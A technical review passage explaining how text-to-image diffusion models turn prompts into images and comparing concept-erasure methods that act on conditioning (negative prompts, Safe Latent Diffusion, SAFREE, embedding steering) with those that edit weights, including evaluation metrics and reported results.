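# Steering generative models through their conditioning inputs or their internals

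## How a prompt becomes an image, and where one can intervene

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, or closely related flow models. Much of the research on controlling them uses Stable Diffusion, a family of models whose weights (the learned numbers that determine what a network computes) anyone can download and edit.

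There are two broad ways to change what such a model produces. A conditioning-side intervention changes the prompt, its numerical form, or a negative prompt (text describing what the image should not contain), and leaves the network that makes the image unchanged. An internal intervention changes how the model computes, by editing its weights or altering its activations, the vectors its layers compute while generating an image.

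Most of the evidence on how steering through inputs compares with steering through internals comes from concept erasure, the attempt to stop a model from generating a named object, style, person or kind of content. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, attribute the demand for erasure to training data scraped from the web, from which models learn to reproduce copyrighted styles and explicit material. This definition of erasure covers only what a model generates, so a model that no longer draws golf balls on request may still retain everything it needs to draw one. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, distinguish erasure from machine unlearning, which tries to cancel the influence of particular training examples, for instance to comply with a privacy law.

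### From noise to picture

Given the prompt "a golf ball on grass", an early version of Stable Diffusion first generates a latent, a compressed array of numbers, and then decodes it into an image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels and used much of their computation on detail that people hardly perceive. Rombach and colleagues therefore first trained an autoencoder, with an encoder that compresses an image into a latent and a decoder that turns a latent back into an image. In Stable Diffusion, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and the diffusion model works entirely on that grid.

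The network that does the generating is the denoiser. During training, a program takes the latent of a real image, adds random noise $\epsilon$ to it, and has the denoiser predict that noise. The training objective is the average squared error of the prediction:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, e)\|^2$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent, $t$ is the step (how much noise there is), $\theta$ stands for the denoiser's weights, and $e$ is the prompt in numerical form. To generate an image, the program starts from a latent of pure noise. The denoiser predicts the noise in it, a procedure called the sampler removes part of that noise, and the cycle repeats. After the last step, the decoder produces the picture in a single pass. The number of steps varies a good deal. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) gives timings for a recent open model at 50 steps and for a version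 the company trained to need fewer at 16.

A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a text encoder turns them into a list of vectors, one per token, called the conditioning embedding $e$. Early Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. Its embedding has room for 77 tokens, with 768 numbers each. The encoder passes information between tokens, so in "golf ball" the vector for "ball" also contains some information about "golf". The encoder runs once per prompt, and $e$ stays the same through every denoising step.

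### Cross-attention

The two routes meet inside the denoiser, which in Stable Diffusion is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent grid and then enlarges it again. At intervals it has cross-attention layers, through which the image features draw on the conditioning embedding. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 of them. Each one computes

$$K = W_K e, \qquad V = W_V e, \qquad h = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

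Each layer has its own weight matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which give every token a key (its row of $K$) and a value (its row of $V$). $Q$ comes from the image side and holds one query vector for each position on the grid. The dot product of a query and a key scores how well that position matches that token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query or key, keeps the scores in a workable range. Softmax converts each position's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and $h$, the activation at that position, is the weighted average of the values.

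As an invented example, suppose only two tokens matter, "ball" and "grass", and consider one position near the middle of the picture. Early on, the latent is mostly noise and both scores are 1, so each weight is 0.5 and $h$ is an even mixture of the two values. Thirty steps later, a round shape has formed there, and the scores are 3 for "ball" and 1 for "grass". The weights become 0.88 and 0.12, so $h$ is now mostly the value for "ball". The keys and values are the same at both steps.

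*Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on this asymmetry. Within a given layer, the prompt alone determines $K$ and $V$. The activation $h$ also depends on the queries, which change with the starting noise, the step and the layer. In a layer that works on the full 64 by 64 grid, a run of 50 steps yields one $K$ and one $V$ but 204,800 vectors $h$. Someone looking for "golf ball" in the model can examine the text representation, which takes one run of the text encoder, or the activations, which requires running the denoiser and recording them. How much the extra computation helps has to be tested by experiment.

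### Where one can intervene

Xie and colleagues sort erasure methods by the component they act on, and the path of the golf-ball prompt gives a slightly finer map.

| Site | What the intervention changes | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | The wording, before the text encoder runs | Conditioning |
| Conditioning embedding | The vectors in $e$ | Conditioning |
| Text-encoder weights | The mapping from words to $e$ | Borderline |
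| Denoiser weights | Matrices such as $W_K$ and $W_V$ | Internal |
| Activations | Vectors such as $h$, during generation | Internal |
| Combination of noise predictions | The direction of each denoising step | Conditioning, in the case of a negative prompt |

A language model could remove the golf ball in the first row of this table by rewriting the prompt as "a ball on grass". One row down, a program could remove from $e$ the component that corresponds to golf balls. An edit to the denoiser's weights could make the words "golf ball" produce the keys and values that "sphere" produced before the edit. In that case "sphere" is the anchor concept, the harmless concept onto which the edit maps the target. A program could also subtract a golf-ball component from the activations $h$ at every step.

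Weight edits are permanent, whereas the other interventions have to run again for every image. For a company that generates images on its own machines, this difference mostly affects running costs. If the company publishes the model for download, only the weight edits are certain to be included in the files.

Editing the text encoder falls between steering a model through its conditioning inputs and steering it through its internals. It changes weights, but it leaves the denoiser as it was and affects the picture only through the text representation that the denoiser receives. Kim and Qi point out that an edited CLIP encoder can therefore be moved to any other image model that relies on CLIP. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) tested this by placing an edited encoder in Flux, a newer model, with no further training.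 The edit still suppressed the target concept, and unrelated prompts still produced good images. A second encoder-editing method, Diff-Q, had only a limited effect in the same test, so portability depends on the edit.

Negative prompts steer the image without changing the user's prompt or any weight. At each step, the sampler ordinarily obtains two noise predictions from the denoiser, one with the prompt's embedding and one with the embedding of an empty prompt. In what is called classifier-free guidance, it then exaggerates the difference between them to tie the picture more closely to the prompt. A negative prompt replaces the empty one, so each step also leads away from whatever the negative prompt describes. The denoiser works as usual, and the intervention is in the arithmetic that combines its outputs. This is unusual for a conditioning-side intervention because both predictions depend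 on the current latent, so the push away from "golf ball" changes as the picture takes shape.

### Models that process text and image together

In the models described so far, input and internals are fairly easy to separate, because $e$ enters the denoiser from outside and nothing in the denoiser alters it. The same is true of *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), a larger Stable Diffusion that many erasure studies also test. SDXL triples the size of the U-Net and adds a second text encoder, but it keeps cross-attention.

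Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) argued in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* that feeding a fixed text representation into the network was "not ideal". Their model, Stable Diffusion 3, replaces the U-Net with a transformer that processes both text and images. It cuts the latent into patches of 2 by 2 cells and treats each patch as a token. Text and image tokens have separate weights but form one joint sequence in every attention operation. The model then splits the attention output back into image vectors and text vectors and passes both to the next layer. *Seg4Diff* (2025) breaks this joint attention down into four interactions: image with image, image with text, text with image, and text with text.

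The text vectors change as they pass through the network. In the first layer they do not yet depend on the image, but from the second layer on they contain information about the half-formed image, and therefore about the starting noise and the step. The keys and values for "golf ball" are then no longer a function of the prompt alone. Changing $e$ before it enters the network is still a conditioning-side intervention, whereas changing the text vectors ten layers further in means changing activations, even though those vectors were computed from the same words. In Esser and colleagues' model, a single summary vector of the prompt, together with the step number, also adjusts the computation in every block.

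Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX models share this general plan. The text encoder has changed most since. Stable Diffusion 3 and the first FLUX combine CLIP with T5, a larger language model. *DiTailed* (2026) notes that Qwen-Image instead takes its text embeddings from a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text. FLUX.2 also uses a vision-language model, with 24 billion parameters (Black Forest Labs, 2025). NVIDIA's *Speed Up Image Generation with FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes a smaller one in FLUX 3 Image Klein, which still combines its text and image streams through joint attention.

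The change of architecture has complicated erasure research. Many older methods edit the key and value matrices of cross-attention layers. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EraseAnything++* that Flux has no such separate layers, so those edits do not carry over directly. The text embeddings are also larger. T5's has 256 tokens of 4,096 numbers each, making it about 18 times the size of CLIP's. Fan and colleagues still found a linear correlation in Flux between text embeddings and attention maps, so a word remains linked to its effect on the image. Experiments also lag well behind released products. Moon and colleagues ran their main tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with SDXL and the first generation of FLUX as extensions, in the same year that Black Forest Labs published *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026).

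These newer models are also flow models, which learn from straight lines between data and noise. If $x_0$ is a clean latent, the noisy version is $z_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$ along that line. It follows that $\epsilon = z_t + (1-t)v$, so a velocity prediction can be converted into a noise prediction. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) writes classifier-free guidance for flow models exactly as for diffusion models, with velocities in place of noise, so one can still intervene at the last site in the table.

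### How researchers score an intervention

Evaluating any method, wherever it acts, means asking whether it removes the target concept, what else it changes, and whether the removal holds when someone tries to bring the concept back.

Researchers usually measure removal by generating many images from prompts that call for the target concept and counting the share in which an automatic detector finds it. This share is called the target detection rate. Moon and colleagues use 10,000 prompts per concept from the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark. Their detector for art styles and cartoon characters is a vision-language model given a yes-or-no question about each picture; for celebrities and nudity they use specialised classifiers. Lower rates are better, but even the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores below 1 on the same prompts, with 0.855 for characters, 0.655 for styles and only 0.377 for nudity.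 Kim and Qi call essentially the same quantity the "erasure success rate", which is confusing because a low value means success.

Researchers measure side effects in several ways. One is retention, the detection rate for concepts that should have stayed unchanged. When Moon and colleagues erase Van Gogh, they generate 1,000 images for each of nine other painters and average the detection rates. They again use the unedited model as the baseline, which scores 0.636 for styles. Nudity has no obvious neighbours of this kind, so they instead use a score based on concepts close to it in CLIP's text space.

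Image quality in general is the business of the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID. An image-recognition network converts a set of real pictures and a set of generated ones into feature vectors. With $\mu$ for the mean of each set and $\Sigma$ for its covariance (how the features vary together), the distance is

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

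and a lower value means that the two sets look more alike statistically. Moon and colleagues compute it on 30,000 images from captions of everyday scenes, where unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 comes to 13.20. Over so many ordinary scenes, an edit could ruin a neighbouring painter and barely move the number. FIDs from different papers are also hard to compare. Esser and colleagues, for one, calculate theirs on features from CLIP.

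The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP converts both into vectors, and the score is their cosine similarity, usually multiplied by 100. It should stay high for retained concepts and fall for erased ones. In the style experiments of Moon and colleagues, the scores range from about 12 to 27, so a difference of a few points is large. The score is an imperfect check on early Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP's text encoder and so shares some of its blind spots.

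Researchers use recovery tests to check whether a removed concept stays removed. They run the same detector on images generated from unusual or optimised inputs and report the detection rate, which again should be low. Moon and colleagues use 1,000 such prompts per concept in their main comparison. Interpreting the result requires the unedited model's rate, which is 0.688 for Elon Musk but 0.042 for the film character Buzz Lightyear. Because these prompts rarely produced Buzz Lightyear even before erasure, a low rate afterwards is almost no evidence that he has been removed.

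Moon and colleagues also combine target detection, retention, FID and recovery into a single harmonic mean, an average that one low value pulls down sharply. They first convert FID into $\exp(-\mathrm{FID}/20)$, which gives the unedited model a quality score of only 0.52. An edit that removed a style completely, withstood every recovery prompt and changed nothing else would score about 0.73.

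## Methods that change the conditioning

The simplest conditioning-side method after rewording the prompt is to type an unwanted concept, such as "golf ball", into an image generator's negative-prompt field. This works through classifier-free guidance, which combines two noise predictions at every step. Some later methods refine how the predictions are combined, and others change the prompt embedding instead.

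### Classifier-free guidance

An earlier method for making generated images match a condition used the gradient of a separate classifier, trained on noisy images, to push each sampling step towards the desired class. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) showed how to get a similar effect using only the diffusion model.

Write $\epsilon_p$ for the noise prediction with the prompt's embedding and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ for the prediction with an empty prompt. Up to scale, a noise prediction points towards less probable latents, so $\epsilon_p \approx -\sigma_t \nabla \log p(z_t|e)$ and $\epsilon_\varnothing \approx -\sigma_t \nabla \log p(z_t)$, where $\sigma_t$ is the noise level. By Bayes' rule, $p(e|z_t)$ is proportional to $p(z_t|e)/p(z_t)$. The two predictions therefore contain an implicit classifier, which scores how well a noisy latent fits the prompt:

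$$\nabla \log p(e|z_t) = -\frac{1}{\sigma_t}(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

Guidance gives extra weight to latents that score well, by sampling from $p(z_t|e)\,p(e|z_t)^w$. In terms of noise predictions, this becomes

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_p + w(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing) = (1+w)\,\epsilon_p - w\,\epsilon_\varnothing$$

The derivation assumes exact predictions. Ho and Salimans point out that the difference between two outputs of a trained network may not be the gradient of any classifier, so the support for the formula comes from experiments.

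Many programs use a guidance scale $s = 1 + w$ and compute the same quantity as $\epsilon_\varnothing + s(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing)$. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), the model ignores the prompt at a scale of 0, follows it as it learned to in training at 1, and above 1 also moves away from what it would generate without the prompt.

The model has to learn to work without a prompt, so training replaces the condition with an empty one in randomly chosen examples. In Ho and Salimans' experiments, replacing it in 10 or 20 per cent of examples worked about equally well, and replacing it in 50 per cent worked worse.

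Guidance also reduces variety. On 128 by 128 pixel images from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the best FID was 2.43, at $w = 0.3$. At $w = 4$, FID rose to 21.53, although individual images became easier for a classifier to recognise. Stable Diffusion commonly runs at a guidance scale of 7.5, which is $w = 6.5$.

### Negative prompts

Ho and Salimans remarked that the subtracted prediction might find other uses. Users of Stable Diffusion found one in the negative prompt, whose prediction $\epsilon_n$ takes the place of $\epsilon_\varnothing$:

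$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_p - w\,\epsilon_n = \big[\epsilon_p + w(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing)\big] - w(\epsilon_n - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

The second form is equivalent to the first but shows the effect more clearly. The bracket is the ordinary guidance towards the prompt, unchanged. The last term pushes away from the negative prompt with the same strength $w$. A user who wants to remove golf balls more firmly therefore has to raise $w$, which also makes the picture follow the prompt more closely.

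An invented example uses the prompt "a ball on grass", the negative prompt "golf ball", $w = 2$, and two of the many numbers in the latent.

| Prediction | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt, $\epsilon_\varnothing$ | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Prompt, $\epsilon_p$ | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Negative prompt, $\epsilon_n$ | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Guided, with the empty prompt | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Guided, with the negative prompt | 0.10 | 0.40 |

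Both texts raise the prediction for the first number, "golf ball" by more, and their effects largely cancel. The same can happen to any feature a golf ball shares with other balls, such as roundness. The prompt doesn't change the prediction for the second number, so ordinary guidance leaves it at 0.20, but the negative prompt moves it to 0.40.

The negative prompt replaces the empty prompt in the denoiser pass, so it adds no running time. If the denoiser hardly responds to the words in the negative prompt, $\epsilon_n$ hardly differs from $\epsilon_\varnothing$ and the push away from those words is close to zero.

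### Safe Latent Diffusion

The first prominent safety method of this kind kept the empty prompt and added a third prediction. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, described unwanted content in a fixed text of 20 terms, among them "hate", "violence" and "nudity". With $\epsilon_S$ for the prediction from that text, each step uses

$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + s\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing - \gamma), \qquad \gamma = \mu\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

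The factor $\mu$ has a separate value for every number in the latent:

$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min(1,\ s_S\,|\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S|) & \text{where } \epsilon_p - \epsilon_S < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

(The paper prints a maximum instead of a minimum, but its explanation describes a cap at 1.) The threshold $\lambda$ sets where the safety term acts, and $s_S$ controls how quickly it reaches full strength. A warm-up period leaves the safety term out of the first steps so that the composition can form, and a momentum term carries part of each step's safety adjustment into the next.

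The example above shows how this method differs from a negative prompt when "golf ball" is the unwanted text, the guidance scale is 3 (the same as $w = 2$), and the method is at its weakest setting, with $\lambda = 0$, $s_S = 200$ and no momentum. After the warm-up, the first number meets the condition because 0.30 is below 0.40, and $\mu$ reaches its cap. The result is $0.10 + 3(0.20 - 0.30) = -0.20$, a stronger push than the negative prompt gave. The second number does not meet the condition and stays at 0.20.

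To test the method, Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts from Stable Diffusion users and generated ten images for each. Two automatic classifiers flagged 39 per cent of the unmodified model's images as inappropriate. The share fell to 29 per cent at the weakest setting, 19 at medium, 13 at strong and 9 at maximum. With an ordinary negative prompt containing the same text, it was 18 per cent. The paper's conclusion that negative prompts remove less inappropriate content holds only against the strong and maximum settings. The true rate at maximum may be close to zero, because the classifiers wrongly flag about 9 per cent of harmless images.

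Image quality as measured by FID fell slightly at the maximum setting, with the score rising from 14.43 to 18.76. In a user study, however, participants judged the images as good as or better than the originals about 63 per cent of the time. The maximum setting is also much less selective, because its threshold of 1.0 lets the safety term act almost everywhere. Schramowski and colleagues found that this setting often changes a picture about as much as a negative prompt does.

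### When the push takes effect

Schramowski and colleagues chose the warm-up period to protect the composition. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later measured when a negative prompt starts to act, by running Stable Diffusion 2 for 30 steps and recording the cross-attention weights. When "glasses" was in the prompt for a picture of a woman, the weights settled on her head within the first four steps, but when it was in the negative prompt, they did so only at step eight.

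The delay arises because the two predictions come from separate passes over the same latent and are combined only by subtraction at the end. In the pass with the negative prompt, "glasses" has no face to match until earlier steps have formed one. Across a small set of prompt pairs, relative attention to the negative prompt peaked around step 5 for nouns and levelled off around step 10 for adjectives such as "ugly".

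A negative prompt applied too early can even produce the unwanted object. In one example, the model drew no glasses without a negative prompt, but drew them when "glasses" was the negative prompt for only the first three steps. Ban and colleagues explain this in two stages. Subtracting an object's pattern from a blank background leaves a pattern of the same shape, which the denoiser tends to complete. Successive noise predictions are also nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.995 over the first 25 steps, so the tendency outlasts the negative prompt. Their direct test of the first stage used only five prompt pairs.

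Timing also matters for removal. In one test by Ban and colleagues, a negative prompt that began at the first step needed about ten steps to remove an object, while one that began at the sixth needed about four. One that began at step 11 or later removed nothing. They therefore restricted the negative prompt to steps 5 to 15 and tested it on captions from six datasets, using the vision-language model GPT-4V as judge. The restricted prompt removed the object in 54 per cent of cases, against 63 per cent for a negative prompt at every step, but GPT-4V judged its pictures closer to the originals in 83 per cent of comparisons. (A caption in the paper swaps the two removal figures, but the ratio printed beside them fits only this reading.)

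A fixed window still treats every picture alike. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, argued that the push should depend on how likely the unwanted thing is to appear. If $p$ is the probability that the current latent is turning into the target, the ideal is to sample from the model's usual distribution multiplied by $1 - p$. Differentiating the logarithm of that factor gives

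$$\nabla \log(1-p) = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla \log p$$

and hence a guidance strength of $\lambda_0\,p/(1-p)$, where $\lambda_0$ is a constant. When $p$ is 0.01, the strength is about a hundredth of $\lambda_0$. At 0.5 it equals $\lambda_0$, and at 0.9 it is nine times as large.

The method estimates $p$ as it goes along. Let $\mu_n$ and $\mu$ be the average next latents implied by the predictions with and without the negative prompt. Once the sampler has produced the actual next latent $z$, the update is

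$$\log p_{\text{new}} = \log p_{\text{old}} - \frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\big(\|z-\mu_n\|^2 - \|z-\mu\|^2\big)$$

The estimate rises if the latent landed closer to $\mu_n$ and falls otherwise. Computing it requires only predictions that the sampler already has and some tuning constants that steady it.

Koulischer and colleagues removed single classes from models that generate small images, and found that at high levels of removal their method did less damage than negative prompts or Safe Latent Diffusion. Their evidence for text-to-image models is much thinner. They tested five prompts in Stable Diffusion 2, such as "English breakfast" with "egg" as the negative prompt, and did not use a detector to check whether the unwanted objects had gone. When the negative prompt was unrelated to the picture, like "the view of a skyline", their method changed little, while an ordinary negative prompt still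 altered details such as a tea cup.

### Projecting the prompt embedding

These methods all act on noise predictions. A second family acts earlier, on the embedding $e$, to remove the target from the text representation. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu et al., 2024) first looks for suspect tokens and then replaces their vectors.

The user supplies a list of phrases for the target. Their embeddings form the columns of a matrix $C$, and $P_C = C(C^{T}C)^{-1}C^{T}$ projects any vector onto the space that the columns span. For each token $i$ in the prompt, SAFREE averages the embeddings of all the other tokens, written $\bar p_{\setminus i}$, and measures how much of that average lies outside the target's space:

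$$d_i = \|(I - P_C)\,\bar p_{\setminus i}\|$$

A large $d_i$ means that leaving out token $i$ moves the prompt away from the target, so the token must have been drawing it closer. SAFREE flags a token if its $d_i$ is more than 1% above the mean for the other tokens. For example, suppose the words in "a golf ball on grass" have distances of 0.50, 0.53, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.49. The mean of the other distances is 0.5025 for "golf" and 0.505 for "ball", so SAFREE flags both words but not the remaining three.

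SAFREE then computes a replacement vector for each token:

$$p_{proj} = P_{\mathcal I}\,(I - P_C)\,p$$

The factor $I - P_C$ deletes the part of the vector that lies in the target's space. $P_{\mathcal I}$ then projects the result onto the space spanned by the averages $\bar p_{\setminus i}$ to keep it close to the original prompt. This second projection can restore some of what the first one deleted. For example, if the target lies along $(1,0)$ and the prompt's space along $(1,1)$, a token at $(1,1)$ first becomes $(0,1)$ and then $(0.5,0.5)$, which restores half of the target component. The amount restored depends on the angle between the two spaces.

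With $m_i = 1$ for flagged tokens and 0 for the rest, the final embedding is

$$p_{safe} = m \odot p_{proj} + (1-m) \odot p$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Only flagged tokens change because every token vector is likely to have some component in the target's space, by accident if nothing else. Projecting "grass" as well could distort the lawn without doing much about the golf ball. For the same reason, SAFREE does not simply blank out the flagged tokens. Yoon and colleagues tried that and found that it reduced image quality, which they put down to the broken structure of the prompt.

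The selective approach can miss part of the target because the text encoder mixes tokens. If SAFREE flagged only "golf", a trace of it would survive in "ball". The test also compares each word with the rest of the prompt, so no word stands out when all of them suggest the target to the same degree.

The method has two other components. The first uses the similarity between $p$ and $p_{proj}$ to set how many denoising steps use the new embedding, which is between five and nine with the published settings. The second weakens some low-frequency features inside the denoiser. Because the second component changes the model's internals, results for the full method, including its benchmark scores, do not measure the effect of the projection alone.

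### Adding a direction to the embedding

Embedding arithmetic adds a fixed vector, whereas projection removes however much of the target is present. The idea goes back to word vectors of the early 2010s, which represented each word as a list of numbers learned from text. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a point near "queen", which suggested that some differences in meaning correspond to consistent directions.

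For an image model, one writes $n$ pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a golf ball on a table" and "a ball on a table". The averaged difference between their embeddings serves as the direction:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(e_i^{\text{with}} - e_i^{\text{without}}\big), \qquad e' = e + \alpha d$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. Averaging across prompt pairs is meant to cancel features specific to individual prompts, such as tables or lawns. The two prompts in a pair can differ in length, so one must also choose which token positions to compare, or first reduce each prompt to a single vector.

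If two pairs give differences of $(0.4, 0.1)$ and $(0.6, -0.1)$, their average is $(0.5, 0)$. With $\alpha = -1$, an embedding of $(0.5, 0.3)$ becomes $(0, 0.3)$, which removes the golf-ball component. But a prompt without golf balls, at $(0, 0.3)$, becomes $(-0.5, 0.3)$. Projection would leave this prompt unchanged. Arithmetic needs the right $\alpha$ for each prompt, and it relies on the concept having the same direction in every context. Unlike projection, though, it can move an embedding either way along the concept direction. Researchers applied it to social bias in 2026.

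Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, found the direction in another way. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a few active features, many of which match recognisable concepts. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 it reads the tenth of the text encoder's twelve layers and keeps the 32 strongest of 3,072 features for each token. To steer, the program runs a description of the concept, such as "violence, blood", through the text encoder and the sparse autoencoder, scales the active features, and adds the result to the prompt's representation $x$:

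$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + W_{dec}\big(\lambda \cdot \mathrm{ENC}(x_C)\big)$$

Here $x_C$ is the representation of the description, ENC is the autoencoder's encoding stage, and $W_{dec}$ converts features back into ordinary vectors. That conversion is linear, so the added term is $\lambda$ times a fixed set of vectors. This is embedding arithmetic with $\lambda$ in place of $\alpha$ and features in place of paired prompts. Like the simpler version, it shifts a prompt whether or not the prompt contains the concept. It technically changes activations inside the text encoder, but the denoiser only receives a different embedding.

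The share of images with detected nudity fell from 2.59 per cent at $\lambda = -0.1$ to 0.36 per cent at $-0.5$ on the prompts that Schramowski and colleagues had collected. These figures may overstate how well the method works, because Kim and Ghadiyaram had trained the sparse autoencoder on the same prompts. The method also worked well on sets of adversarial prompts that were not in the training data. In a study with 22 participants, viewers preferred the steered versions of harmless images 44.7 per cent of the time and the unsteered versions 44.9 per cent. At higher strengths, though, steering sometimes changed objects such as a park bench along with the targeted concept.

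### Updating the embedding as the image forms

Projection and arithmetic both work from the text alone, without any check on what the denoiser makes of the new embedding. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, closed that gap. Their method, Safe Text embedding Guidance, uses the fact that a noise prediction implies an estimate of the finished latent at any step:

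$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_p}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the amount of noise increases. A scoring function $g$ rates the estimated image, with higher values for safer images. The program then calculates how $g$ would change with each number in the embedding, takes a small step uphill, and uses the new embedding to denoise:

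$$e \leftarrow e + \rho\,\nabla_e\, g(\hat z_0)$$

The step size $\rho$ sets the strength. For nudity, $g$ is the negative of a detector's total confidence. For an artist's style, $g$ uses CLIP to compare how well the image matches the word "art" with how well it matches the artist's name. The estimate depends on the starting noise and the step, so the embedding does too. The method still changes the conditioning, but it loses the main computational advantage of working with text, which is that the embedding is computed only once per prompt.

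Na and colleagues also used the same score to steer the latent directly, and compared the two methods on captions of everyday scenes. Steering through the embedding gave an FID of 22.00 and a CLIP score of 31.14, against 26.90 and 29.97 for steering the latent. The unmodified model had 23.22 and 31.96, so steering through the embedding lost a little agreement with the prompt but no quality by FID. Their mathematical analysis suggests that this method does better than direct steering because it discourages images that have low probability under the model whatever the text. For small steps, its effect on the latent depends on both the score and how the model's own probabilities shift with the embedding. In a two-dimensional test, a scoring function that ranked points correctly but had the wrong shape harmed direct steering much more than steering through the embedding.

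The approach also works on models that process text and image together. At the strongest of three settings, the share of images judged safe on prompts designed to elicit violence rose from 0.11 to 0.70 in FLUX and from 0.12 to 0.68 in Stable Diffusion 3. The strongest setting also changed the images the most from the originals.

### Running time and use on edited models

Three of these papers report timings for several methods on the same hardware. The table gives their results as multiples of the normal running time. The baseline for the timings by Yoon and colleagues is a model with edited weights, which runs at normal speed.

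| Method | What it needs in advance | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | Words for the target | No extra denoiser pass |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | Words, a starting probability, tuning constants | Slightly more arithmetic per step |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | Words for the target | 1.4 to 2.8 times |
| SAFREE | A list of phrases | 1.4 to 1.5 times |
| Embedding arithmetic | Pairs of prompts | One addition per prompt |
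| Concept Steerers | A sparse autoencoder trained on relevant prompts, and words | 1.05 times |
| Safe Text embedding Guidance | An image scorer with usable gradients | 1.5 to 3.2 times |

The wide range for Safe Latent Diffusion comes from different implementations and hardware, since the method adds one denoiser pass to the usual two. The range for Safe Text embedding Guidance reflects how often the method updates the embedding. Its larger drawback is memory use, which Na and colleagues measured at 45.4 gigabytes, compared with 8.2 for the unmodified model, because calculating the gradient requires keeping the denoiser's intermediate results. Lower numerical precision halved memory use with little change in safety.

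These methods can also be combined with a model whose weights have already been edited. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, using four versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 retrained to different degrees to avoid unsafe images. For nudity, the second-strongest version produced safe images for 93 per cent of test prompts. Adding Safe Latent Diffusion raised this to 94 per cent, while adding SAFREE lowered it to 84 per cent.

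For violence, a somewhat stronger weight edit would have worked as well as adding Safe Latent Diffusion or SAFREE to the mildest one. The mildest version produced 19 per cent safe images alone, 58 per cent with Safe Latent Diffusion and 57 per cent with SAFREE. The next stronger version reached 61 per cent alone, and its images stayed about as close to the originals as those from the combination with Safe Latent Diffusion, and closer than those from the combination with SAFREE.

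Shin and colleagues then replaced the written phrases with an embedding fitted to images of the target, which took about 15 minutes per edited model. For nudity in the mildest version, this raised the share of safe images from 48 to 94 per cent with Safe Latent Diffusion and from 57 to 95 per cent with SAFREE, although the images moved further from the originals. Both methods rely on the words for the target. Retraining had weakened the model's response to those words, but the model still responded to the concept when it was supplied in another form.

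## Methods that change weights or activations

A negative prompt or an edited embedding does not reduce the denoiser's ability to draw a golf ball. Some internal interventions retrain large parts of the denoiser, while others edit only the matrices that process its text input, or alter its activations during every generation. A few edit the text encoder instead.

### Fine-tuning the denoiser

Fine-tuning continues the training of a model that has already learned its task. Among fine-tuning methods, later papers most often compare against Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023. ESD trains the denoiser to respond to the target's name as if a negative prompt were steering it away from the target.

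The program keeps a frozen copy of the original denoiser and trains a second copy. Let $e_c$ be the embedding of the target, such as "golf ball", and let $\epsilon^*_c$ and $\epsilon^*_\varnothing$ be the frozen copy's noise predictions with the target's embedding and with an empty prompt. The training objective is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,e_c) - \big[\epsilon^*_\varnothing - \eta\,(\epsilon^*_c - \epsilon^*_\varnothing)\big]\big\|^2$$

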